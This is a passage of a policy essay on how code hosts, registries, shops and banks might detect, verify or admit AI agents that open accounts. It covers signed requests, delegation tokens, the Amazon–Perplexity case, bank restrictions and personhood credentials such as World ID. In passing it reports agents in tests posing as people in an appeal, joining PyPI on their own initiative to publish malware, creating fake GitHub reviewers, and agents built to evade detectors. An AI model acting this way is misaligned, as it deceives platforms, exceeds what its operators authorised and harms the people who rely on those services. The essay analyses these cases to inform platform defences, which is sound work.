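Defenders of detection reply that a sensible platform doesn't rely on one signal. PyPI's 2024 announcement *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* describes layers that include a CAPTCHA, verified email addresses, limits on how fast a client can act, and blocks on some email domains. Each layer can be fairly mild because the others remain if it fails.

Layers can also reduce false flags if the platform acts only when two signals agree. If two detectors were each as good as the one in the example and their errors were independent, both would flag about 900 of the 1,000 agents but only about 40 of the 99,000 people. Then 96% of the joint flags would be right, up from 32% with one detector, though the platform would miss about 50 more agents.

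In practice, detectors' errors are unlikely to be independent. A network detector and a behaviour detector may both flag a blind programmer who connects through Tor, for unrelated reasons, on every visit. An agent built to hide may avoid both. Combining detectors therefore protects ordinary users who look unusual on a single visit more than those whose circumstances always make them look unusual. Before relying on such a system, a platform should measure how often its detectors are wrong about the same people.

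An appeal can correct some of the remaining mistakes if it is quick and a person reads it. Appeals work badly for newcomers, who have no history to point to and may leave. Agents may be less likely to give up. WorkOS reports that one agent in the UK test appealed the suspension of its account as though it were a person. A moderator who judges appeals by how human they sound may restore that agent's account and reject a real user's terse appeal.

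## Verifying and admitting declared agents

If a platform can check declarations and sometimes admits declared agents, operators who are willing to declare their agents don't need to pass them off as people. A platform that bans all agents doesn't have to check declarations, but it also turns away people who use agents for ordinary purposes.

### What a blanket ban would lose

A code host or registry that excluded agents would most obviously lose coding agents, which developers use to fix bugs, prepare releases and set up accounts with the services a program needs. Maintainers who work alone may gain the most from these agents, because they have no colleague to take over routine work.

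Shopping and booking assistants have quickly become consumer products. Meta released its personal assistant, Muse, in September 2026. On October 21, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. OpenAI released its personal agents, called Dots, the same month as Muse, at first only to customers on its more expensive plans. Fortune reported that OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects.

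Zuckerberg's figure counts people who set up Muse, so it doesn't show how many use it regularly or how often it registers on other sites. But if one in a hundred of those people asked it to open one account a month, other platforms would receive 100,000 sign-ups a month from Muse alone.

Agents help some disabled people use badly built websites. A blind user, for example, can describe what they want and let the agent find the unlabelled button. Banning agents does these users the most harm on the sites that are hardest to use, because that is where agents help most.

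Security research is a more awkward case. Researchers need automated accounts to test how well a platform enforces its rules, as the Notre Dame team did in 2024, and an agent could repeat such an audit every month. The British test showed what can happen when researchers lose control of an agent on a public platform. Researchers could register their test accounts with the platform beforehand and give it a phone number to call. This would interfere little with their work unless they wanted to test whether the platform notices unannounced agents.

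### How a signed request works

Browsers and bots already identify their software to websites in a header called the user-agent string. Any program can copy another program's string, so a website can't tell from the header alone whether it is true. An agent credential is a cryptographically signed statement of which agent is acting and, in some designs, for whom. Nobody can forge it without the signer's key.

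Web Bot Auth is a method for signing the requests that a bot or agent sends to a website. It works like this:

1. The agent's operator or provider creates a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and stays secret. The public key can only check them.
2. The operator or provider publishes the public key at a standard address on its own web domain.
3. When the agent contacts a website, its software signs the website's domain name together with the times at which the signature was made and will expire. It sends the signature along with the request, and usually a pointer to the domain that holds the public key.
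4. The website fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
5. The website looks up its own policy for that signer and admits, limits or refuses the request.

Because the signature covers the website's name, someone who intercepts a request to PyPI can't reuse its signature on GitHub. The signature also expires, which limits reuse on PyPI, and the signer can add a one-time value so the site can reject a second copy.

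The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, formed a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025. The underlying signature format became a published standard in 2024, but the rules for using it with bots were still drafts when OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests and Cloudflare began checking such signatures. Early adopters may have to change their software if the drafts change.

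A code host could let a signed agent from a provider it knows skip the CAPTCHA, and give the account a visible label. It could put an agent with a valid signature from an unfamiliar domain through the ordinary sign-up, and reject any request with an invalid signature. If a request has no signature, the host can't tell whether it comes from a person or from an agent whose operator doesn't want to disclose it.

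Signing is easiest for companies that run agents on their own servers, where they can keep the private key. If a company put the same key into software that runs on customers' laptops, a customer could extract it and sign anything. Each hobbyist running OpenClaw at home would need a personal key pair and a domain on which to publish the public key. A programmer could set this up easily, but most other people would find it very difficult.

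### What delegation adds

A signature from OpenAI's servers shows that a request came through OpenAI. It doesn't identify the customer, or show that the customer wanted an account. If one of OpenAI's ten thousand customers uses its agent to send spam, the platform must either ask OpenAI for help or block all ten thousand.

*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation with a chatbot. Parties that deal with the instance could look up information attached to its identifier. A maintainer who received malicious code could then report the instance that sent it rather than a model that millions of people use.

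*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, published by Tobin South and colleagues in January 2025, describes how users could give agents permission to act through three linked tokens, which are small signed records. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. In the third, the user authorises that agent to act and sets the limits. The design extends OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind the permission screens that let one service use an account on another, so platforms could adapt software they already have.

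Suppose the developer with the library that reads dates uses such a system to send her agent to a registry:

| What the registry needs to know | What the delegation would contain |
|---|---|
| Who authorised the agent | An identifier for the developer, from a sign-in service that the registry trusts |
| What it may do | Create one account and publish one named library |
| Until when | Friday at noon |
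| How she can cancel it | The address of a list of cancelled delegations |

The second row is the hardest to fill in. The instruction "Get this published" doesn't specify whether the agent may open an account, choose a licence or add a second owner. South and colleagues propose translating such instructions into explicit permissions that software can enforce and an auditor can read. The developer would still have to check those permissions before approving them, but people often click through permission screens without reading them.

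Cancelling a delegation takes effect only when the registry checks for it. In Anthropic's test, a malicious package did its damage within about an hour. If a registry checked for cancelled delegations only once an hour, an agent could do the same after its operator had cancelled its delegation. A registry should therefore check immediately before each upload. It must also disable any upload token the agent already has, because the token would still work after the delegation is cancelled.

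Agents often hand part of a job to other agents. Each handover should narrow the permissions, so that an agent allowed to publish one library can let a helper write the library's documentation but not publish a second library. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth 2.0 handles a single handover well, but that no deployed standard lets a platform verify a longer chain. They cite a figure that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared access keys. These organisations can't cancel one agent's access without cutting off every other program that uses the same key.

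### Opening an account for an operator

The sign-up procedure that Cloudflare and Stripe introduced in 2026 includes much of what South and colleagues asked for. Stripe vouches for the operator, a spending cap limits what the agent can commit the operator to, and a human accepts the terms. The procedure suits paid services because the operator already needs a way to pay. A free registry that copied it would have to find another company to vouch for newcomers or require them all to open Stripe accounts to share software for free.

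Such a registry could use a less demanding arrangement, modeled on Cloudflare's temporary accounts. An agent could fill in the form and prepare a release, which would stay private until a person signed in, read the terms and claimed the account. This would take the person a minute or two. If an agent had decided by itself to join, like the one in the PyPI test, nobody would claim its account unless it also managed to pose as the person.

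Other protocols cover only parts of the process. According to an April 2026 survey by Otsuka and colleagues, Google's Agent2Agent protocol helps agents find one another but leaves decisions about identity and permission to other systems. A draft submitted to the IETF covers how to issue agents credentials and manage them over their life cycle, though its security sections were unfinished. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, proposed a method that asks a human for consent while the agent works. Otsuka and colleagues object that people can't answer requests as fast as agents make them. That is a good objection when an agent takes hundreds of actions an hour, but an agent rarely needs to open an account, and its operator can reasonably be expected to answer one request when it does.

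### What a credential leaves unproved

A valid credential is not evidence that an agent will behave well. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so verifying what an agent is can't guarantee how it will behave. If AISI's agents had signed their requests to GitHub, the signatures on the malicious pull request would all have been valid. But GitHub would have known whom to contact, and might not have had to wait for AISI to notice the problem.

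The agent behind a credential can also change. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who registers a respectable agent, builds up its reputation and then swaps in a malicious model. The paper proposes tying the credential to a fingerprint of the model and comparing the agent's later performance with its record. This might expose a crude substitution, but it seems less likely to expose an agent that behaves normally for months and then uploads one bad package. Honest operators also change models, sometimes every few weeks.

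A credential also doesn't show that there is only one agent, or only one per person. Operators can copy an agent and give each copy its own key. Ramil and colleagues list this threat as a swarm of agents whose identities are each valid. If the developer in the earlier example wanted forty accounts to praise her library, forty delegations from forty mailboxes would all pass the check, unless the sign-in service had established that each mailbox belonged to a different person.

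The operator may be dishonest from the start. Anyone can buy a domain for a few dollars, publish a key there and carry out an attack with valid signatures. The signatures would help investigators only as far as the domain's registration records were accurate.

Keys can also be stolen, and a platform can't tell a key's owner from a thief who has copied it. The package in Anthropic's test obtained working login credentials from one of the machines that installed it. Agents that carry keys with permission to publish would be attractive targets for similar malware.

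Credentials have some use despite these weaknesses. A platform can attach a history to a key, and an operator who wants to keep that history has a reason to supervise the agent. But the platform still has to examine what the agent does.

### Who could become a gatekeeper

If signatures are easy to obtain, platforms will want someone to tell them which signers to trust. Cloudflare is an obvious candidate because it handles traffic for many websites and keeps a directory of verified bots. An agent missing from that directory could be shut out of thousands of sites whose owners never made a decision about it. Being listed doesn't guarantee entry either. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare's controls blocked Manus even though it was listed.

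Payment companies could gain similar influence, as Stripe already has over Cloudflare's sign-up procedure. Large model providers could too, if platforms admitted agents signed by OpenAI or Google and treated all others as suspect. Someone running an open model on a home computer would then face more checks than a large company's customer, regardless of how either agent behaved. Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web" among the risks of the OpenID Foundation's approach.

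Ramil and colleagues propose a scheme without a central registrar, so no company could refuse to issue an identifier. Each agent has an identifier derived from its own public key, and a time-limited delegation ties the agent to a responsible human. A shared register, usually a blockchain, records which credentials have been cancelled. But they assume in their threat model that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, so one attacker could still pose as many newcomers, the problem Douceur described.

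A platform can reduce the gatekeeper's power and still require credentials. It might accept any valid key, give each new key a small allowance, and raise it as the agent builds a record on that platform. The home operator would start slowly but wouldn't need anyone's approval. A patient attacker could still build a good record to misuse later.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

A platform that can identify an agent can also refuse it, so some agent makers don't disclose their agents. In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive beforehand that it wouldn't allow this, and Amazon sued in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of committing computer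 fraud by failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and refusing to stop.

Amazon at first won in court against Perplexity. In March 2026 a federal judge in California barred Perplexity from sending agents into Amazon's systems and, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. The law firm Cooley then suggested, in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), that other websites might want their terms to require agents to identify themselves.

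The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order on August 4. Judge Milan Smith, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), traced the dispute to Perplexity's decision not to disclose in Comet's user-agent string that an AI agent was active. Disclosure would have let Amazon block the assistant. The two companies still disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

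Amazon argued that the assistant is more than a browser because it acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, and that Perplexity itself was therefore entering Amazon's computers without permission. It also said agents endangered customers' data. RetailWire reports a further complaint that, because advertisers pay for human attention, Amazon has to detect and filter out the ads that agents load before it can bill advertisers.

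Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without making Apple a visitor to the shop. According to Law360, it also accused Amazon of trying to stifle a competitor, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. Mozilla and three other organisations supported Perplexity in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The court quoted a passage in which they said that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never do so directly.

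The court largely accepted this account. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. Smith concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. He worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, partly because only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

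The decision concerned a temporary order, on the facts then before the court, and Smith expressly left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. The ruling therefore does not settle whether an agent must identify itself or whether a platform may refuse one that does. If an operator asks an agent to open an account, a court could perhaps treat the operator as the person gaining access, but the reasoning fits less well when an agent registers on its own initiative, because no user has directed the tool to that website.

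Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

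Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that users' passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

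Amazon has the better argument about identification. A truthful label is very easy for an agent maker to add, and would let Amazon filter advertising traffic and trace mistakes without guessing. Its argument for refusing every labelled agent is weaker, because the label would solve some of the problems Amazon complains about. Its remaining objections are partly commercial, since agents skip sponsored results and personalised pages, and Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools. As long as a truthful label gets an agent blocked, a company in Perplexity's position has a strong reason to leave it out.

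The delivery comparison also helps Amazon less than it seems to, because a delivery app displays a restaurant's menu in the app itself, whereas Comet's user has an Amazon account and could place the same order by hand. A website designed for people could be overloaded if each customer sent software that checked ten thousand prices an hour, but Amazon could limit the number of requests.

### Why American banks refused agents

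Banks have a stronger case for refusing agents because an agent's mistake can empty an account. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions there. Customers can still give certain outside services limited, read-only access to their account information. Bank of America is restricting agents while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase is keeping outside agents out until it has built its own protective tools.

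The evidence that agents have misbehaved in bank accounts is thin so far. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some agents tried to do things their users apparently hadn't asked for. Morgan Stanley had seen no such case, according to a person familiar with the matter. Charles Schwab's chief executive, who gets a daily report on how many times the firm has blocked an agent, said "it's not many".

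Customers often give agents their bank username and password, which a reporter in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) explained breaks the bank's terms. A person in the industry told Dunya News that a bank can't treat the resulting transactions as unauthorised, since the customer shared the login. The customer may have trouble getting the money back. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the question to test consumer protection law and end in litigation.

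The banks also have a great deal of money at stake. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that agents could move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, while the average American checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. A customer with $10,000 in an average checking account would earn about $320 more a year by moving it to an account paying 3.3%.

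So banks profit from the inertia of the same customers who would gain from an agent. Their worry about liability may still be sincere, and according to Albu, regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. But a bank that wanted only to prevent unauthorised payments could offer delegated access, with a spending limit and human approval for each transfer. Customers would no longer need to share passwords, and the bank would have a record of what each had allowed. If banks still refuse agents once they have such a system, it will be much harder to believe that they need time to settle liability.

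Citigroup's distinction between reading and transacting would suit a package registry too. Anyone can download packages from PyPI without an account, so an agent that only reads needs no credential there. The registry could refuse an agent's upload unless the agent presents a delegation. It would then have to decide what to require from a person who uploads with an ordinary program, because that upload can look the same as an agent's.

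## Asking for proof that a person stands behind the account

An operator can create as many agent credentials as it likes, so a platform that wants to stop one operator from posing as forty users has to count people instead of credentials. Proof of personhood lets a platform do this without learning anyone's name. The limit on accounts per person is the same whether agents or a person run the accounts.

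*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a system could work. An issuer, such as a government, company or nonprofit, gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then show a platform that they are a real person without revealing anything else. The design relies on the fact that AI systems in 2024 could not pass as a person face to face or forge modern cryptography.

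### A different pseudonym on each platform

The process has four steps:

1. A person enrols with an issuer and offers evidence that they exist, such as a passport or an eye scan.
2. The issuer checks whether that person already has one of its credentials. With a passport, it can look up whether anyone has enrolled with the same number.
3. The person's phone creates a pair of keys. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials, and the private key stays on the phone. The issuer can mark the passport number as used without recording which key belongs to it.
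4. When the person signs up on a platform, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is "I hold a private key that matches one of the public keys on the issuer's list."

The proof alone wouldn't limit how many accounts one person could open, because a hundred sign-ups by one person would look like sign-ups by a hundred anonymous people on the list. The phone therefore also computes a number, called a nullifier, from the holder's credential and the platform's identity. The same person always gets the same number on the same platform, and the platform can't recover the credential from the number.

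The table follows the developer who wanted forty accounts to praise her library, on a registry that allows one account per person. Its numbers are short for readability. Real ones would be long enough that two people would practically never share one.

| Who signs up, and where | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, on the registry | 4817 | New number, so the registry opens an account |
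| The developer, on the registry again | 4817 | Number already used, so the registry refuses |
| Her colleague, on the registry | 9023 | New number, so the registry opens an account |
| The developer, on a code host | 2256 | New number, so the code host opens an account |

The registry limits her to one account and knows her only by the number 4817. If it compares records with the code host, they won't find a number in common. The issuer can't connect her accounts either, because it doesn't have her private key. If the registry suspends 4817 for abuse, she can't use a new email address to open another account there.

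A platform can also set a higher limit. Adler and colleagues suggest that it might allow each person three accounts with no visible link between them. One way to do this is to include a slot number from one to three in the calculation and require proof that the number is in that range. The developer would then have three pseudonyms on the registry and no valid way to compute a fourth.

Other data can still link her accounts. Websites already recognise people by their browsers, and a personhood credential doesn't prevent that. If the registry also requires an email address, as PyPI does, and she uses the same address on the code host, anyone who holds both records can match her accounts.

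Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, so that people who distrust one can choose another. But each extra issuer raises the limit on accounts per person. If the registry accepts three issuers and the developer enrols with all of them, she gets three accounts, two of which can praise her library. Two fake admirers will persuade far fewer people than thirty-nine. The registry could reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

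### Documents, biometrics and vouching

The method depends on the issuer checking that nobody enrols twice. This is fairly easy with official documents that carry a chip with signed data, as many passports do, because the issuer can confirm that the document is genuine. Without a chip, an online check often relies on a photograph of the card, which AI can fake. Unlike in a legal-identity check, the platform never sees the document. British Columbia already issues a similar credential. But about 850 million people have no official identity document, and someone with two nationalities may hold two passports.

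Biometric systems measure part of the body, such as the iris or a fingerprint. Nearly everyone has something to measure, but the issuer must compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled, so small errors add up. With 18 million people enrolled, a system that wrongly matched one pair of people in a billion would still turn away about 1.8% of honest newcomers. The issuer must also trust its scanners, since a tampered one could enrol people who don't exist.

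A vouching scheme relies on existing members to confirm that newcomers are real. It might start with a group who have met in person, and admit a newcomer once enough of them have vouched. Newcomers don't need a passport or a scan. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but poor evidence that they have enrolled only once, because a person can ask colleagues to vouch for one credential and a football team to vouch for another. Such schemes have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity, which relies partly on vouching, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

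Vouching is therefore probably the weakest of the three methods for a platform mainly worried about fake personas. Documents seem a better starting point than biometrics in countries where most people already have a suitable one, because the issuer doesn't need to collect new biometric data.

### World ID in 2026

The largest personhood scheme, World (formerly Worldcoin), uses biometrics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the project, and Tools for Humanity develops it. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes its scanner, the Orb, as a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that the person is unique. The person then receives a World ID.

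World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. Eightco, a company that holds World's cryptocurrency, reported 16.9 million that September (Eightco, 2025) and more than 18 million in July 2026 (Eightco, 2026). Growth therefore slowed from almost seven million people in about nine months to little more than one million in the next ten. Only about 1.1 million users were in North America in spring 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

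More than 39 million people have joined World's network, and over half have never had an Orb scan. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the app handles three types of proof, but that proving someone is a distinct human still requires an Orb. A platform that wants to limit accounts per person must ask for this Orb-based proof.

The companies that have adopted World ID mostly use it to assure one person that another is real. Tinder is extending a trial from Japan to the United States that lets users show a real person is behind a profile, and World has a tool for reserving concert tickets for verified people. In October 2026, World released a version for Zoom video calls to businesses. Okta, which sells sign-in software, and Vercel, which hosts web applications, are working with World on ways to confirm that a human approved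 an AI system's action. None of these companies runs a public package registry, so there is little evidence yet of how such a check would affect one.

Regulators in several countries have restricted the project, often because World gave its cryptocurrency to people who enrolled. Brazil banned such payments in January 2025 because money might influence whether people consent, especially vulnerable people (Biometric Update, *Brazil bans TFH from offering compensation for biometric data*). Colombia ordered World to close in October, partly for the same reason, according to Biometric Update. That month the Philippines told World to stop processing personal data, and the company asked the regulator to reconsider. In November Thailand banned the scans and ordered the deletion of 1.2 million of them (The Record, *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*, 2025). These closures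 may partly explain why enrolment slowed.

European regulators have focused on the iris code, a digital pattern that the Orb computes from its images. Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), ordered the foundation behind World ID to erase codes collected between July 2023 and December 2024 if it still used them to check new users. It also reprimanded the company for storing codes in plain text until May 2024. The company replied that it had stopped doing this and now splits each code into pieces held in separate databases, as Biometric Update reports. It has appealed, seeking a ruling on whether this technology counts as anonymisation under European law, according to Euronews (2024). If it does, data protection rules would largely not apply to the stored pieces. The appeal was still pending in July 2025.

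The newer design didn't convince Spain's regulator either. The company argued that it doesn't process sensitive biometric data because it isn't trying to identify anyone. AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026), a formal warning issued in February, answers that the code is used to confirm that a person is unique and hasn't registered before, which may be enough to make it biometric data. The regulator also wants the company to consider alternatives that don't use biometrics. The warning is neither a fine nor a finding that the company broke the law, as PPC Land (2026) points out, but the company postponed its return to Spain.

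The Spanish warning also distinguishes between checking a person against their own stored record and identifying them among everyone's records, which generally needs a much stronger justification. Unlocking a phone requires only the first kind of check, but a biometric personhood scheme needs the second because it has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Better encryption can reduce the risk of a leak, but it doesn't remove the need for that comparison.

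### When someone else uses the credential

A credential shows that a person enrolled at some point, but not that the same person, or any person, is signing up now. The platform receives the same valid proof if the holder has lent the credential to a friend, sold it or handed it to an agent, or if a thief has copied it.

If a platform accepted unlimited proofs from each holder, one willing person could verify thousands of accounts and pass them to bots. Adler and colleagues call a business that does this an authentication farm, and compare it to the services that already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs for bots. A limit per person makes such a business much harder to run, because someone who wants forty accounts on a registry that allows one per person must find forty people.

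Those people may not be hard to find, though. Adler and colleagues expect holders to be reluctant to sell their only credential, but a holder can use it to verify one account, sell the account and keep the credential. Someone who never writes software has no use for an account on a package registry, so they would lose nothing by selling one. If such accounts cost $20 each, the developer's thirty-nine extra accounts would cost her $780, which is too much for most pranks but very little for a criminal who expects to steal thousands.

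The limit is even less useful against an attacker who needs only one account, such as the agent that published malware on PyPI. A personhood check might still have stopped that agent, because it had no body to enrol and never found the money for a phone number, let alone to buy another person's proof. The check would not have stopped an agent whose operator had enrolled and given it the credential. A limit would have helped more in the GitHub incident, by making the fake reviewers harder to create.

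Expiry dates limit how long a sold or stolen credential can be used. If credentials last ninety days, a buyer has to return to the seller about four times a year. But an account stays open after the credential behind it expires unless the platform asks for new proof, perhaps before an upload. Frequent renewal also burdens honest holders, especially if it means another trip to a scanner.

An issuer could instead check now and then that the original holder still has the credential. Adler and colleagues think this is hard to do without collecting more personal data. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes a product for banks that combines World's credentials with liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. Such a check makes it harder to lend the credential at that moment, but the person can hand the session to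 an agent a minute later. AI-made video may also fool the check, a danger Adler and colleagues raised about identity checks by video call.

A platform can suspend a pseudonym at once, but other platforms don't know which of their own users it belongs to, so someone suspended for selling access on one site has no record of it on the others. The issuer could cancel the whole credential. But if it keeps no link between people and keys, in order to protect privacy, it can't tell which key to cancel when someone reports a theft. Backup codes can help holders who saved them.

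If the replacement for a lost credential has a new private key, it also produces new pseudonyms, so a suspended user can report a loss and rejoin without being recognized. An issuer that allowed one replacement a month would let a persistent abuser do this twelve times a year, but a stricter issuer may lock out someone who really has lost their phone. A thief who misuses a stolen credential can also get its owner banned from a platform they have never visited, so platforms need an appeal process even when the cryptography works perfectly.

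### Agents that share one person's allowance

Giving a credential to an agent can be legitimate. Adler and colleagues propose letting a person vouch for an AI assistant without giving their name. If the assistant causes harm and the person does nothing about it, the platform can suspend the person's right to vouch for others. Anyone the assistant harms still can't sue its operator, because the credential doesn't reveal who that is.

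World launched a version of this idea, AgentKit, in March 2026. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, found it ironic that a company founded to protect people from bots was now "helping bots borrow a person's humanity". The operator first verifies at an Orb. According to the documentation of Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents to use, the operator then registers the agent's wallet (a cryptographic key pair of the kind used to hold cryptocurrency) in a shared register called AgentBook.

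Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes how Exa, a search service for AI agents, handles an agent that arrives without an ordinary access key. Exa sends the agent a challenge, which the agent signs with its wallet. Exa then checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous number for the person behind it. If that person has free searches left, the agent can use one; otherwise it must pay. Agents with the same person behind them share one allowance, so an operator gains no free searches by adding a second agent.

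A code host could use the same method to fix a weakness in GitHub's machine accounts, where an owner with fifty agents may have to run them all from one account. Each agent could have its own key and label, so the host could suspend one without suspending the others, but their pull requests would still count toward their owner's limit.

AgentBook seems to give up some of the privacy in Adler and colleagues' design. Exa can tell that two wallets belong to one person because the register returns the same number for both. Another service that consults the register could presumably get that number too and compare its records with Exa's. Computing a different number for each service would prevent this.

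The allowance belongs to the person rather than the agent because operators can copy agents freely. Otsuka and colleagues note that one configuration may run as thousands of instances at once, and that nobody can enforce uniqueness among them without tying each to particular hardware. Even a key locked inside a single chip would prove only which machine had signed, and several copies of an agent might take turns using that key.

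Counting registered agents is therefore counting keys. A thousand copies that share one key count as one agent, while one agent with five keys counts as five. A limit of five agents per person would do little to restrict how much work those agents can do. A limit of twenty uploads a day across all of a person's agents would apply no matter how many copies the person ran. *Toward Web 4.0* suggests that a good reputation or a financial bond may be enough for agents that pose less risk.

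Sharing an allowance doesn't show that the person wanted a particular account. An agent with standing permission to use someone's credential could join a registry on its own initiative, as the one in the PyPI test did, and its account would still be linked to a properly verified human. The platform could ask the person to approve each new account, which is close to what Okta and Vercel are trying to build.

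### Exclusion, power and pressure

Compulsory proof of personhood would exclude people who can't get a credential. Refugees often lack documents, and older people may struggle with the technology. World has verified 18 million users, about one in 450 people globally, so a registry that accepted only World ID would exclude nearly everyone. Adler and colleagues reply that platforms should accept several kinds of credential and, at least at first, require one only for additional features. They add that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity they can use online, and that a more accessible credential might let some of them use services they can't use now. Vouching or widely available scanners could make this possible, but a credential based on passports would do little for people without passports.

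Issuers would also gain considerable power. An issuer could refuse to enrol dissidents or decide which platforms may use its credentials. A dishonest issuer could also add 10,000 keys for invented people to its list and create 10,000 accounts on every platform that trusted it. The platforms would have trouble noticing, because the proofs hide which key each account used. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, published code and possibly an international body to oversee issuers. They also count on competition between issuers, although every issuer a platform adds lets one person open more accounts.

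Commercial ties make independent oversight more important. Altman runs a company that sells AI agents and co-founded one that sells protection against unwanted ones. Torpey reports that some of the financial firms set to be the first to try World ID on Zoom, or their cryptocurrency arms, had bought World's token, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand. Adler and Hitzig were both affiliated with OpenAI when they published their paper. The paper discloses the connection with World and says it doesn't endorse any particular system. It also argues for having several issuers, which would weaken World's position if platforms followed the advice.

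People may also feel pressure to prove themselves in places where nobody used to ask. World offers to put Orbs in its clients' offices, and an employee whose manager suggests a scan may not feel free to refuse. Adler and colleagues explain how pressure could build without any formal requirement. If trustworthy people can easily verify their agents, they will tend to do so, and others will start to distrust any agent whose operator hasn't. Adler and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because a voluntary scheme could then expose bad operators. But this works only if all honest people can verify easily. Someone who lives far from an Orb, or who objects to having their eyes scanned, would look as suspicious as a fraudster.

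The proponents' best reply is that platforms desperate to keep out fake users may otherwise demand passports from everyone, and a credential that reveals no name would better protect people's privacy. This is persuasive for a service that already asks for identity documents. But PyPI asks newcomers only for a working email address, so a compulsory personhood check there would add a requirement without replacing a more intrusive one. An optional check that raised an account's limits would put less pressure on people, at least until so many had taken it that accounts without it began to look suspicious.

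## Asking for a phone number, a payment or an identity document

PyPI gives an account to anyone with a working mailbox. A platform that wants more can ask for a phone number, a payment or an identity document. Each is harder to fake than the last and reveals more about the person. None of these checks detects an AI agent, because an operator can give an agent a phone number, a card or a scan of a passport. They work by making each account cost something, or by giving the platform someone to find when someone uses an account to do harm.

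### What each check establishes

A phone check is the weakest of the three checks. The platform texts a code to a number, and entering the code shows that the visitor could read a message sent there. The platform still doesn't know whose number it is. The phone company may know, because some countries require people to register their SIM cards. Zimbabwe made registration compulsory in 2013, according to *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025).

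Visitors can pass a phone check without owning a phone, because some websites lend out disposable numbers and display the incoming texts publicly. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that nearly 80% of the messages in its collection contained a one-time code, and that people mostly used these sites to get past account checks. Google, Facebook and even banks were still sending codes to such numbers.

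A payment shows that someone controls a working card or account. The bank usually knows the holder's name, so an investigator may be able to get it even if the platform never sees it. But a thief can pay with someone else's card, and *SoK* (2023), a paper on verifying online users, put the price of fake cards at $25 to $300 each.

Payment also doesn't show that an account's name is true. Twitter (now X) used to give blue check marks to accounts whose identity it had confirmed, and then began selling them. *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) recounts that someone obtained one for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free.

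An identity document, used for a know-your-customer (KYC) check, is the only one of the three meant to identify the person to the platform.

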